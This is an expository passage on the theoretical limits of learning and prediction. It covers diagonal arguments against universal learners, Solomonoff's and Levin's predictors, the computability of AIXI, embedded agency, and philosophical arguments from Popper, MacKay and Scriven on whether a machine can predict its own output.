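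Zeugmann and Zilles also report work by Karlis Podnieks on learners that only have to be right some fraction of the time. Alternating between two learners' hypotheses gives a sequence in which at least half the hypotheses are correct in the long run, which is enough to learn the Blums' union. Podnieks proved that lowering the required fraction from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4 and so on, makes more classes learnable each time. So none of these fractions is low enough to make the class of all total computable functions learnable, because lowering it further could then add no more classes.

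### Weaker kinds of success

Some requirements that look like common sense make learning harder. Rolf Wiehagen proved that learners can identify more classes of functions if their hypotheses may contradict data they have already seen. Case's example is the class of functions that take only finitely many values, the largest of which is the number of a program for the function. A learner can identify these functions by always guessing the largest value it has seen so far. Its early guesses may contradict the data, but it eventually settles on a correct program. Case proves that no learner can identify this class if its hypotheses must always agree with the data it has seen.

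Other researchers relaxed the standard for success. In the table below, an error is an input on which a program returns the wrong value or never returns one. Each standard makes more classes learnable than the one above it.

| What the learner must do from some point on | Can one computable learner do it for every total computable function? |
|---|---|
| Name the same program, with no errors | No |
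| Name the same program, with at most n errors | No, for any fixed n |
| Name the same program, with finitely many errors | No |
| Name programs with no errors, possibly a new one each time | No |
| Name programs with finitely many errors each, possibly a new one each time | Yes |

Case and Smith proved that every increase in the number of permitted errors makes more classes learnable. Case had been thinking about physicists who kept using the classical explanation of how prisms bend light even though it failed for X-rays, and he wanted to know whether tolerating a slightly faulty theory could be an advantage.

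This advantage comes entirely from errors in which the program gives no answer. If the learner's final program gives a wrong value, the learner will eventually detect the error and can correct it, and a finite number of corrections does not stop it from settling on a program. But when a program has not yet answered on some input, the learner cannot generally tell whether it ever will. Case and Smith concluded that Karl Popper's principle that scientific theories should be refutable needs revision, because experiments can refute a theory that makes a wrong prediction but may be unable to show that a theory will never give any prediction for a particular case.

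The learner could store all the data so far in its hypothesis and use the faulty program only for later inputs. Once the data extend past the last error, every hypothesis it names is correct. But the stored table keeps growing, so the learner keeps naming longer programs and never settles on one. This meets the fourth standard, which Case and Smith called behaviourally correct learning. According to Case, a learner can achieve the full power of this standard only if there is no bound on the size of its correct programs.

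Even a behaviourally correct learner cannot learn every total computable function, by another diagonal argument. An opponent adds 0s to the data until the learner's current hypothesis gives a value for some future input. The opponent then makes the true value at that input different. Repeating this makes infinitely many of the learner's hypotheses wrong.

Leo Harrington found that the limit disappears if the hypotheses may keep changing and each may have finitely many errors. Kötzing gives the construction. After seeing n values, Harrington's learner names a program that does the following on input x:

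1. Run each of the programs 0 to n on all n inputs seen so far, for at most x steps each.
2. Find the lowest-numbered program that reproduces all n values within this limit.
3. Run that program on x and output the result, or output 0 if no program passed.

Let p be the lowest-numbered program that is correct for the function. Every lower-numbered program gives a wrong value or fails to answer somewhere, so enough data will exclude them all. After that, p is the first program to pass whenever x is large enough for p to finish its checks in time. The hypothesis is therefore correct for all large x, so it makes only finitely many errors.

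But x may have to be very large. Suppose that p takes 2ʸ steps on input y, that no faster program on the list fits, and that the learner has seen 1,000 values. Its hypothesis does not accept p until x reaches 2⁹⁹⁹. For every smaller x it outputs 0, so it could be wrong about every value that anyone will ever check. When more data arrive, the learner forms a new hypothesis, which needs even larger inputs before it accepts p.

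A better-designed learner could not remove this problem entirely. Case, Chen and Jain discuss the hope that an improved version of Harrington's learner would make few mistakes about the near future. Case reports their finding that any learner this general makes badly placed errors on infinitely many computable functions. Kötzing's results give a simple reason to expect such errors. If the hypotheses were eventually always right about the next value, running them would predict every total computable function, and no predictor can do that, even one that may fail to answer on some data.

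Making a learner even slightly more general can also force some of its correct programs to be less efficient than necessary, as Case, Chen and colleagues found in *More General Machine Learners Yield More Complex or Information-Poor Learned Programs*.

### How complex must a good predictor be?

A less ambitious aim is to predict every sequence that is reasonably simple. Legg measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. This length depends on the programming language, so Legg's results hold only up to a constant.

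A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For instance, the predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated its beginning. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. This is because the program q, which generates a sequence that the predictor p fails to learn, is only a constant length longer than p. If p were much shorter than n bits, that sequence would have complexity below n, so it would be one of the sequences p was supposed to learn.

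In principle, a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every infinite sequence produced by a program of up to n bits. Legg's example stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce digits forever. To predict digit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 digits. It then predicts the digit given by the first of these h programs that agrees with the data so far. When k is large, only the programs that run forever can have produced so many digits, so the predictor eventually settles on the right sequence. Storing h takes at most about n + 2 log₂ n bits. However, no program can calculate h for every n, so the proof shows that a suitable predictor exists without showing how to find it.

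Despite these bounds, a learner can predict sequences more complex than itself, because computation time matters more than program length. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the n-th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all but finitely many n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one that fits those digits. The limit 2ⁿ can be replaced by 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or by any faster-growing computable function, so only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute need a complex predictor.

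So a short learner with enough time can predict much longer learners, provided that they work within a known time limit. It does not learn the sequence that defeats it, because the program that generates that sequence has to run the learner and so exceeds the time limit. Being fast does not free a learner from the original problem either. Legg notes that the lower bound also holds for complexity measures that account for time, since swapping the final digit adds almost nothing to the computation.

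Legg also proved that for any suitable formal system there is a number m such that, if n is greater than m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a program could search through all the system's proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n. The predictor would therefore have a complexity of at most about log₂ n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction when n is large.

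Legg states this theorem for consistent systems, but the proof also requires the system to be right about the predictors it certifies. He estimates m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, but gives no calculation. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Someone could still write down such a predictor and use it successfully without a proof. More limited results can also still be proved. For example, Legg proves in one paragraph that the short predictor learns every sequence computable within its time limit.

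## Does Solomonoff's universal predictor escape the diagonal argument?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable pattern. No program can calculate its predictions, so it does not refute Putnam's argument. Leonid Levin later reformulated Solomonoff's ideas so that the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, but this holds only for the probabilities of whole sequences. The probabilities of the next digit, which a learner needs, are harder to compute, and a diagonal argument still applies to them.

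### A weighted average of all computable hypotheses

A measure gives a probability to every finite sequence of 0s and 1s. The probability of a sequence x must equal the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1, its two continuations by one digit. A measure is computable if a program can calculate its values to any desired accuracy. One example is the fair-coin measure, which gives every sequence of n digits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Another is a measure that gives probability 1 to a single computable infinite sequence.

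Every computable measure has a program, so we can number them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. In the simplest of Solomonoff's proposals, as Sterkenburg presents it, each measure gets a positive weight w(i). If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is also a measure:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

This is the mixture. After a sequence x, its probability for a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

A mixture of just three hypotheses works in the same way. Let the hypotheses be the sequence 111111… with weight 1/4, the sequence 101010… with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/2. Suppose the data are 10101….

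| Digits so far | Next digit | Probability the mixture gave it | Total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1 | 5/6 | 1.68 |
| 101 | 0 | 9/10 | 1.83 |
| 1010 | 1 | 17/18 | 1.91 |

The first 0 rules out 111111…, and every digit after that makes the coin hypothesis less likely. The mixture quickly learns the pattern that Laplace's rule never learns, and its total loss approaches 2 bits from below.

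This limit of 2 bits comes from the weight of 1/4. A predictor's total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole of x, because the probabilities of successive digits multiply. The mixture must give x a probability of at least w(i)μᵢ(x), since that is one of the terms in the sum. Therefore

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The mixture loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than hypothesis i does. For a hypothesis with weight 2⁻¹⁰, that is at most 10 extra bits, even over a trillion digits. If that hypothesis predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, because each such digit adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss.

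By a consistency theorem, if the data are sampled at random from any measure in the class, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 to that measure's predictions. For instance, if each digit is independently a 1 with probability 0.7, the mixture's probability for a 1 almost surely approaches 0.7.

The consistency theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data, which may be false. The loss bound doesn't need this assumption, because it holds for every sequence. Sterkenburg therefore considers treating the measures in the mixture as rival predictors instead of hypotheses about the world. On this reading, the mixture will predict almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever process generates the data.

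### Why the mixture is outside its own class

The loss bound also gives a short proof that the mixture is not computable. If it were, Putnam's procedure would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture loses at least one bit per digit. But some measure in the class assigns this sequence probability 1, and that measure has a positive weight. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰, the mixture can lose at most 10 bits on the sequence, yet it must have lost at least 11 after 11 digits. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough digits.

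The mixture is therefore not one of the computable measures that it averages. A program can easily average the three hypotheses in the table. The problem is that no program can list exactly the computable measures, for the same reason that no program can list exactly the total computable functions.

Solomonoff's mixture predicts almost as well as every computable predictor, but it is not computable itself. So if only computable predictors count as methods that someone could use, the mixture is not the best possible predictor.

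### Levin's larger class

Allowing programs to run forever made it possible to list all the computable partial functions. Levin did something similar for probabilities, in these steps:

1. Take a monotone machine, which reads a stream of 0s and 1s and writes another stream, without ever erasing what it has written.
2. Feed it the results of fair coin tosses, and let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x.
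3. Include machines that may stop writing. For example, a machine could copy its first input digit and then write 1s forever if that digit was 1, but nothing more if it was 0. Then ν(0) is 1/2, while ν(00) and ν(01) are both 0. Half of the probability has gone missing, so ν is a semimeasure and not a measure.
4. List all the monotone machines. A program can do this because it does not have to check which ones write forever.
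5. Build a universal machine that uses the first part of its input to choose a machine from the list, then feeds the rest of the input to that machine.

Let Q(x) be the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when its input is random. Q is a mixture of the semimeasures of all the machines on the list. A machine whose code is k digits long has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, since that is the chance that the random input begins with its code. The universal machine is a monotone machine, so it is on the list, and Q is therefore one of the semimeasures in its own mixture.

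The semimeasures that monotone machines produce are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. To approximate ν(x), a program can run the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Each time it finds an input that makes the output begin with x, it adds the probability of tossing that input. It leaves out any input that extends another such input, so that it never counts the same tosses twice. The total rises towards ν(x), but the program cannot generally tell how far below ν(x) it still is.

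| | Functions | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Class that no program can list | Total computable functions | Computable measures |
| New freedom | A program may never answer | A machine may never write another digit |
| Larger class, which a program can list | Computable partial functions | Lower semicomputable semimeasures |
| Universal member | The universal program | Q |

Q's larger class includes every computable measure, so the first mixture's loss bound still holds for Q, and Q's predictions still converge on all computable patterns.

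Putnam's procedure has to find a digit with a probability of 1/2 or less, so it does not work directly on a quantity that a program can only approximate from below. A rising approximation can confirm that a probability is above 1/2, but one currently at 0.4 might still rise to 0.9.

### The predictions are ratios

Sterkenburg argues that Levin's construction does not produce a universal learning machine. A learner has to give a probability for the next digit, and the probability of a 1 after a string x is Q(x1)/Q(x). A program can approximate both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall. For example, if the estimates of Q(x1) are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, and those of Q(x) are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375.

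A cleverer way of calculating the ratio would not solve this, because the predictions are not lower semicomputable at all. The first proof appeared in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. Sterkenburg gives a simpler one that adapts Putnam's argument. Suppose the predictions were lower semicomputable. Then a program could build a sequence as follows:

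1. Search for a number of 1s that, added to the sequence so far, would make the predictor give yet another 1 a probability above 1/2.
2. Add that many 1s, followed by a 0.
3. Go back to the first step.

Every search succeeds, because the sequence so far followed by 1s forever is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. With an approximation that rises toward the probability, the program could detect when the probability passed 1/2 and stop searching, so the resulting sequence would be computable. But the predictor gives each of the sequence's infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so each 0 adds more than one bit of loss. The total loss would be infinite, which contradicts the finite bound on the predictor's loss for any computable sequence.

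The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on them, although a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. But the class of all limit-computable predictors has no best member, because the original diagonal argument applies to it too. A machine that can look up whether any given program halts can calculate a limit-computable predictor's probabilities to any accuracy. It can therefore carry out Putnam's procedure and build a sequence that the predictor never learns. This sequence is also limit-computable, so another predictor in the class predicts it perfectly.

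The same argument applies to predictors that need stronger oracles. Sterkenburg concludes that no level of the standard hierarchy of computability contains a predictor that is universal for that level. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures avoids the problem only because membership depends on the probabilities a predictor gives to whole sequences. That seems an odd way to decide which prediction methods are possible, since using a method requires getting predictions from it.

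One could drop the requirement that the method be computable and value Q only because it learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg replies that the first mixture does this too. That mixture is also simpler, and its probabilities sum to one.

### Can an uncomputable ideal guide approximations?

Solomonoff accepted that his predictor was uncomputable but thought it could serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. A program can approximate it by limiting the length of the hypotheses it considers and the number of steps it runs them for. As these limits increase, the results approach the ideal. Defenders can compare this with ideals of rationality that no human meets but people can still try to approach.

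Sterkenburg argues that a learner using such an approximation must stop calculating at some point to make its prediction, so something must determine when it stops. If a program determines this, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's procedure defeats it. If no program could determine it, a learner cannot really use the method.

Q's predictions also depend on the choice of universal machine. One machine may have a short code for endless 0s, and another for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. After ten 0s, the first may assign a high probability to another 0, and the second to a 1. Defenders reply that such differences fade as data accumulate. Any two versions of Q give each other a positive weight, so their predictions converge with probability 1, although on some exceptional sequences they never do.

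Sterkenburg reports a dilemma for anyone who answers the worry about computability with approximations and the worry about arbitrary choices with convergence. The convergence theorem requires each predictor to give a positive probability to everything that the other does. But every computable measure gives a probability of 0 to some infinite computable sequence, such as its defeating sequence, whose probability at least halves with each further digit. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. In an extreme case, one predictor treats every digit as a fair coin toss and another is certain of 0s forever. If the data are all 0s, the first always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1.

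We could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but they would then all exclude some computable patterns from the start, which Solomonoff's predictor was meant to avoid. A defender might instead say that a machine's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that its program merely estimates them, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine that makes every prediction by a computable rule.

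I think the dilemma refutes the idea that approximations inherit the ideal's universality, but they can still be useful. Legg's short time-limited predictor, for example, is provably reliable within its range, though the proof does not depend on any resemblance to Q. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable universal machine and limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore does little to narrow the choice of which predictor to build.

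### AIXI

Predicting a sequence does not change it, whereas an agent's actions can affect what it sees next. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's approach to agents with an idealised design called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI's hypothesis class as all lower semicomputable environments, which give probabilities for the percepts that follow any series of actions.

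AIXI averages these environments into a mixture ξ and plans ahead. For a fixed number of steps, let V(h) be the most reward that it can expect after a history h of actions and percepts. Then

V(h) = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae)),

where the sum covers every possible percept e, r is the reward in e, and V is 0 once no steps remain. AIXI takes an action that achieves this maximum. If the environments ignore the agent's actions, then according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor.

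Leike and Hutter use a diagonal argument to prove that AIXI is not computable. Suppose it were. Then a program could run an environment that calculates AIXI's action at each step. The environment gives no reward while the agent takes the same actions, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has taken a different one. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in the mixture, say 1/1,000.

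In this environment AIXI receives no rewards, so its expected average reward eventually falls below 1/1,000. But the environment fits all the data, so the environment's weight is still at least 1/1,000, and acting differently from AIXI would bring an expected average reward of at least 1/1,000. Since AIXI always takes the best action, it would have to act differently from itself, which is a contradiction.

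AIXI is further from computable than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, AIXI as usually defined for an unlimited future is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and increasingly accurate approximations of their values may never confirm the tie. A modified version that counts rewards received before an environment ends, and chooses actions within a small margin of the best, is limit-computable.

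The hypothesis class does not contain AIXI or another agent like it. Consider an environment containing a second AIXI that breaks ties by a fixed rule, receives the first agent's actions as percepts, and sends back its own actions. If this environment were lower semicomputable, a program could approximate the probability of each possible response from below until one estimate passed 1/2. The true response has probability 1 and the others 0, so the program could compute the second AIXI's action, which is impossible.

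Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that results that rely on the true environment being in AIXI's class do not apply here. The usual theorems therefore give no reason to expect two AIXIs to play well against each other, though this does not prove that they would play badly. Even when the environment is in the class, those theorems cover only predictions for the actions that AIXI takes. With an unfortunate choice of universal machine, AIXI may start out almost certain that leaving some routine would permanently end all rewards. If the routine gives reasonably high rewards, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never discovers the mistake.

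Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that includes its own actions in the data it predicts by applying Solomonoff's distribution to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI's total loss on percepts can grow without limit even in an environment where each percept repeats the action before it. This happens for some uncomputable sequence of actions. The original AIXI's loss is bounded whatever the actions are, because its class of environments contains this one.

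Rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn this environment and every other deterministic one in the original class. Wyeth and Hutter also caution that their counterexample relies on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, so how well it would do in practice is still an open question.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe that an agent of this general kind usually has to be more powerful than its environment. They avoid this requirement by giving agents and environments access to the same reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random.

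### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a person playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible game in his head, but he is not in the game and never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and it may contain copies of her.

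Their complaint is that AIXI has to be much larger than any world it considers, while no agent is larger than a world that contains it. They are not objecting that nobody could run AIXI. A theorist can learn from an idealised model that no computer could run, as long as the model resembles the real thing in the right respects. Even if the true environment is outside AIXI's class, its predictions lose only a bounded amount compared with those of any computable predictor. But the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume that the true environment is in the class.

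Demski and Garrabrant also write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", since a fully detailed model of the world would include an equally detailed model of the agent. Kleene's theorem shows that this claim is too strong if the model is only a description. It is much more plausible if the agent has to run the model in full, as program d tried to do. They allow that an agent might have a correct description of the world's laws and starting point but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

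Even a very large agent would have trouble if the world reacted to its model. In another of their examples, someone has to map the final route of a road that is still being built, but the builders will see the map and intend to build the road somewhere else. More paper or time would not help the mapmaker, since any route the map shows will be wrong. If the builders planned to follow the map instead, a map of any route they could build would be correct.

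## Can a machine predict its own next output?

A machine can often predict its own next output. Logic alone rules this out only when the machine has the prediction before it acts and is able and disposed to contradict it. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers and scientists argued for broader limits, but their arguments need further assumptions, mostly about how detailed the prediction must be and how quickly the machine can calculate it.

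### Before the act, after it, or sealed away

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a device with a green bulb and a red bulb, one of which will light at a set time. A predictor has to indicate which bulb it will be by pressing a green or a red button. But each button makes the bulb of the other color light, so every prediction is wrong, even if the predictor knows exactly how the device works.

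The outcome can be different if the prediction doesn't affect which bulb lights. Suppose the predictor writes down "green" and locks it in a drawer, and the device chooses a bulb by some other rule. The prediction may well be right, even if the device would have lit the other bulb had it received the prediction.

The predictor can be part of the same machine. For example, one part might add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time and light the green bulb if the total is even. Another part could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get the total, 500,000,500,000, in a few steps and correctly predict green long before the slow part finished.

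A prediction that arrives after the act is harmless too. A machine could keep a record of its starting state, light a bulb at noon, and then spend the afternoon simulating what it did up to then. The simulation can give the right answer, and the machine can no longer make it wrong. By then, though, the answer is useful only as an explanation.

If the machine has the prediction before it acts, the result depends on how it responds. With two bulbs there are four possible responses.

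| Response | Bulb if the prediction is green | Bulb if the prediction is red | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always light green | Green | Green | Green |
| Always light red | Red | Red | Red |
| Follow the prediction | Green | Red | Either |
| Oppose the prediction | Red | Green | None |

A correct prediction is a fixed point of the response, and only opposition has no fixed point. Opposition rules out a correct prediction only if the device can carry it out. If a fault makes the green bulb light whatever happens, predicting green is correct even for a device built to oppose predictions. A prediction can also be correct when someone is able to defy it. Most people could skip lunch, but they usually eat it even after hearing a prediction that they will.

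Syrakos argues that the device is not evidence for or against determinism, the view that the world's earlier states and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. The device follows fixed rules, so anyone who sees the predictor press the green button can work out that the red bulb will light. The predictor can work this out too, but cannot indicate it without changing the outcome.

Syrakos also distinguishes the puzzle from the halting problem, which concerns what a program does over an unlimited run. The puzzle's time limit is fixed in advance, so a fast enough computer that didn't affect the device could simulate it until noon.

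### Popper's calculating machine

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future states, even if exact laws governed everything it did. He was attacking an idea associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that a powerful enough mind could calculate the whole future from the present. Popper insisted that the predictor is a physical part of the world it predicts. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his later summary of the result, that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

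Popper argued, in part, that a predictor cannot keep up with its own activity. A complete description of what it is doing would have to include the work of producing that description, which adds more to describe. The narrator of the novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem, because he takes a year to write about one day of his life.

Popper also used Gödel's theorems, as Takács notes. He considered a machine that is asked whether, at some later time, it will be able to answer a question about the consistency of all the information it then has. Because of Gödel's second theorem, he thought the machine could not settle in advance what it would do. This doesn't follow, because a machine's response to a question can be predictable even when the question is mathematically unanswerable. For example, an engineer could build the machine to print an error message whenever it meets a question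 of this kind, and the machine could easily predict that message.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, called the argument that no calculator can predict its own future a reasonable one. The argument is reasonable if the calculator has to predict every step in order, including the steps it spends predicting, as with program d, but some machines can predict single outputs of their own, as the adding machine shows.

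### MacKay and the person who hears the prediction

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who wrote about the brain, asked in 1960 whether a person should believe a correct prediction of their own choice. *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011) sets out his argument, drawing on an article by C. Tinker. MacKay assumed that the brain works mechanically and that any change in a person's beliefs involves a physical change in their brain. He then imagined a scientist with a complete and accurate description of the state a person's brain will be in a moment later.

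Onlookers would be right to believe this description of a person's brain, but it describes the brain of someone who does not believe it. If the person came to believe it, their brain would change and the description would be false.

The scientist could instead prepare a description adjusted to be accurate if the person believes it. The person would then be right to believe it, but would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because their disbelief would make it false. MacKay concluded that no complete description of this sort is binding, where a binding description is one the person would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve. He took this to be enough for free choice, even in a world where onlookers can predict everything.

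The philosopher John Thorp objected that a person and an observer can sometimes both correctly accept an adjusted prediction. MacKay could agree, since he claimed only that the person need not accept it. William Hasker objected that if the scientist has correctly foreseen that the person will believe the prediction, then the person will believe it and has no real power to make it false. MacKay replied that this confuses what someone is psychologically capable of with what they are rationally obliged to believe. JLS concludes that the dispute depends on what one means by freedom, which seems fair, since Hasker, unlike MacKay, thought that a free choice must have no sufficient prior cause.

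MacKay's argument rules out a binding prediction of a person's complete brain state, but not of every choice they make. A prediction is binding if it comes true whether or not the person believes it, like a prediction of green for a device that always lights green. A complete description of the brain can't be binding, because it includes the belief itself. MacKay thought that nobody could give a chooser a binding prediction even of their choice between porridge and prunes. But someone who hates prunes will choose porridge whatever they have heard, so they would be right to believe a prediction of porridge and wrong to disbelieve it.

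A forecaster who knows how someone will respond to hearing a prediction can look directly for one that will still be correct after the response, which is how some published predictions come true. MacKay therefore went too far when he also wrote that allowing for the effects of telling someone a prediction would require allowing for the effects of that allowance, and so on without end. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) argues that adaptive control theory, an established part of engineering, refutes a similar claim.

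### Scriven's contrary chooser

Someone who knows how a predictor works might be able to calculate its prediction even if it is kept secret. Scriven (1965) built an argument on this possibility in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. In one of his examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The agent never announces a prediction, but the driver can infer it, drive more carefully and prove it wrong.

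Scriven's argument involves a predictor and a chooser who meets these conditions:

1. The chooser has at least two alternatives and is able to carry out each of them.
2. The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the alternatives.
3. The chooser knows all the information that the predictor uses, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing.

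Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will pick a certain alternative. The predictor and the chooser both infer this, and the chooser then picks something else, so the information must have contained an error. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either is false or implies no prediction. He thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep quiet, because "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

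Scriven argued that knowing a chooser will defy a predictor rules out only the predicted alternative, which leaves 99 if there were a hundred. If there are only two, it determines the choice, but the chooser may also want to defy whoever uses this reasoning to predict it. A chooser with n alternatives can defy up to n − 1 predictors at once.

Scriven applied the argument to computers too, since it is easy to program one to act against predictions. He also considered the case in which people predict their own choices, and concluded that psychologists could never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do.

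However, his claim about what the information implies is too strong. In a deterministic world, complete information about both parties implies what the chooser will do, even if neither can derive it in time. For example, the text of program d with a time limit implies an output that d's simulation never reaches.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a similar gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure matters only if the predictor had enough time to finish, and it is certain only if the chooser, whom they call the avoider, also had enough time to copy the predictor's calculation. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time, but the time each needs depends on how long the other calculates. Suppose both are programs and simulating one step of another program takes two steps.

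| Predictor's limit | Avoider's limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The predictor simulates the avoider's entire run, sees that the avoider runs out of time, and correctly predicts its default choice |
| 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | The avoider simulates the predictor's entire run, including the guess it makes when time runs out, and does the opposite |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Neither finishes, so the predictor's guess may or may not match the avoider's default choice |

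No choice of limits lets both of them finish, whether or not they use simulation. If both finished, the predictor would have reasoned perfectly from true information to a false conclusion, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a proof that his hidden assumption is false.

Reversing its first prediction doesn't help the predictor, because an avoider with enough time reproduces the final prediction. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help Scriven either, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop.

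For every predictor there could be an avoider that defeats it, but no single avoider defeats every possible predictor. Putnam's argument about predictors and sequences has the same structure.

Lewis and Richardson's reply works only if the avoider has to calculate the prediction. If the predictor must announce it at eleven o'clock and the avoider acts at noon, the avoider needs no more computing power than Syrakos's device with two buttons and two bulbs, and giving the predictor more time makes no difference.

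A machine that predicts its own choice has no more time than the machine it is predicting, so if it waits for a full simulation of that choice, then, like program d, it will never choose. Some philosophers have proposed a more general rule for people, that we cannot assign probabilities to actions we are still deciding between. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) reports that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold this view, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject it. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives Spohn and Levi's view from a principle against circular choices, similar to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others used to block logical paradoxes. Such a rule prevents the contradiction, but it also forbids harmless predictions, such as a correct one made by someone who tends to do what they expect to do.

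### When no shortcut exists

The adding machine could predict its output because there was a much faster way to get the answer. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems have no such shortcut. For a limit such as n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in about n³ log n steps but no program can solve in substantially fewer than n³. "Substantially fewer" means that the number of steps divided by n³ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem holds for any limit that a program can calculate within that limit.

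The proof is another diagonal argument. Consider a program H that does the following with an input x of length n:

1. Treat x as the text of a program, followed by filler that the program ignores.
2. Simulate that program on the input x, and give up after n³ log n steps.
3. If the simulated program returned 0, output 1. Otherwise, output 0.

Suppose some program E always gave the same answers as H in substantially fewer than n³ steps. Simulating k steps of E takes H roughly k log k steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on E. If H is given the text of E padded with enough filler, n is large enough for the simulation to finish in time, and H gives a different answer from E. This contradicts the assumption that they always give the same answers, so no such program exists.

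A machine running H therefore cannot contain a part that always predicts H's answer in substantially fewer than n³ steps, because that part would be a program like E. The theorem covers every method of prediction, including ones other than the full simulation that the counting argument about program d ruled out. The gap between the time H takes and the time a forecast must take is small, since log₂ n is only about 10 when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 1,000,000.

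The theorem applies to a single forecaster that must be right on every input. It does not rule out a forecaster that stores the answers for a thousand particular inputs, or one that is quick and right on most inputs. The theorem measures time in steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer elsewhere could predict H's output before H produces it. Installing that computer in the machine as its forecaster would change little, because the machine could then use it to run H.

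### Observers that are part of what they observe

A machine may also have too little memory to predict itself. Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof applies to classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the classical result holds because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

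Suppose a machine with 10 bits of memory is in a room with three switches, and nothing else in the room can change. The memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the room, including the machine, has 2¹³ = 8,192, so each state of the memory is compatible with eight states of the room. If the position of one switch determines whether a green or a red bulb lights at noon, the machine could be in the same state before either one lights.

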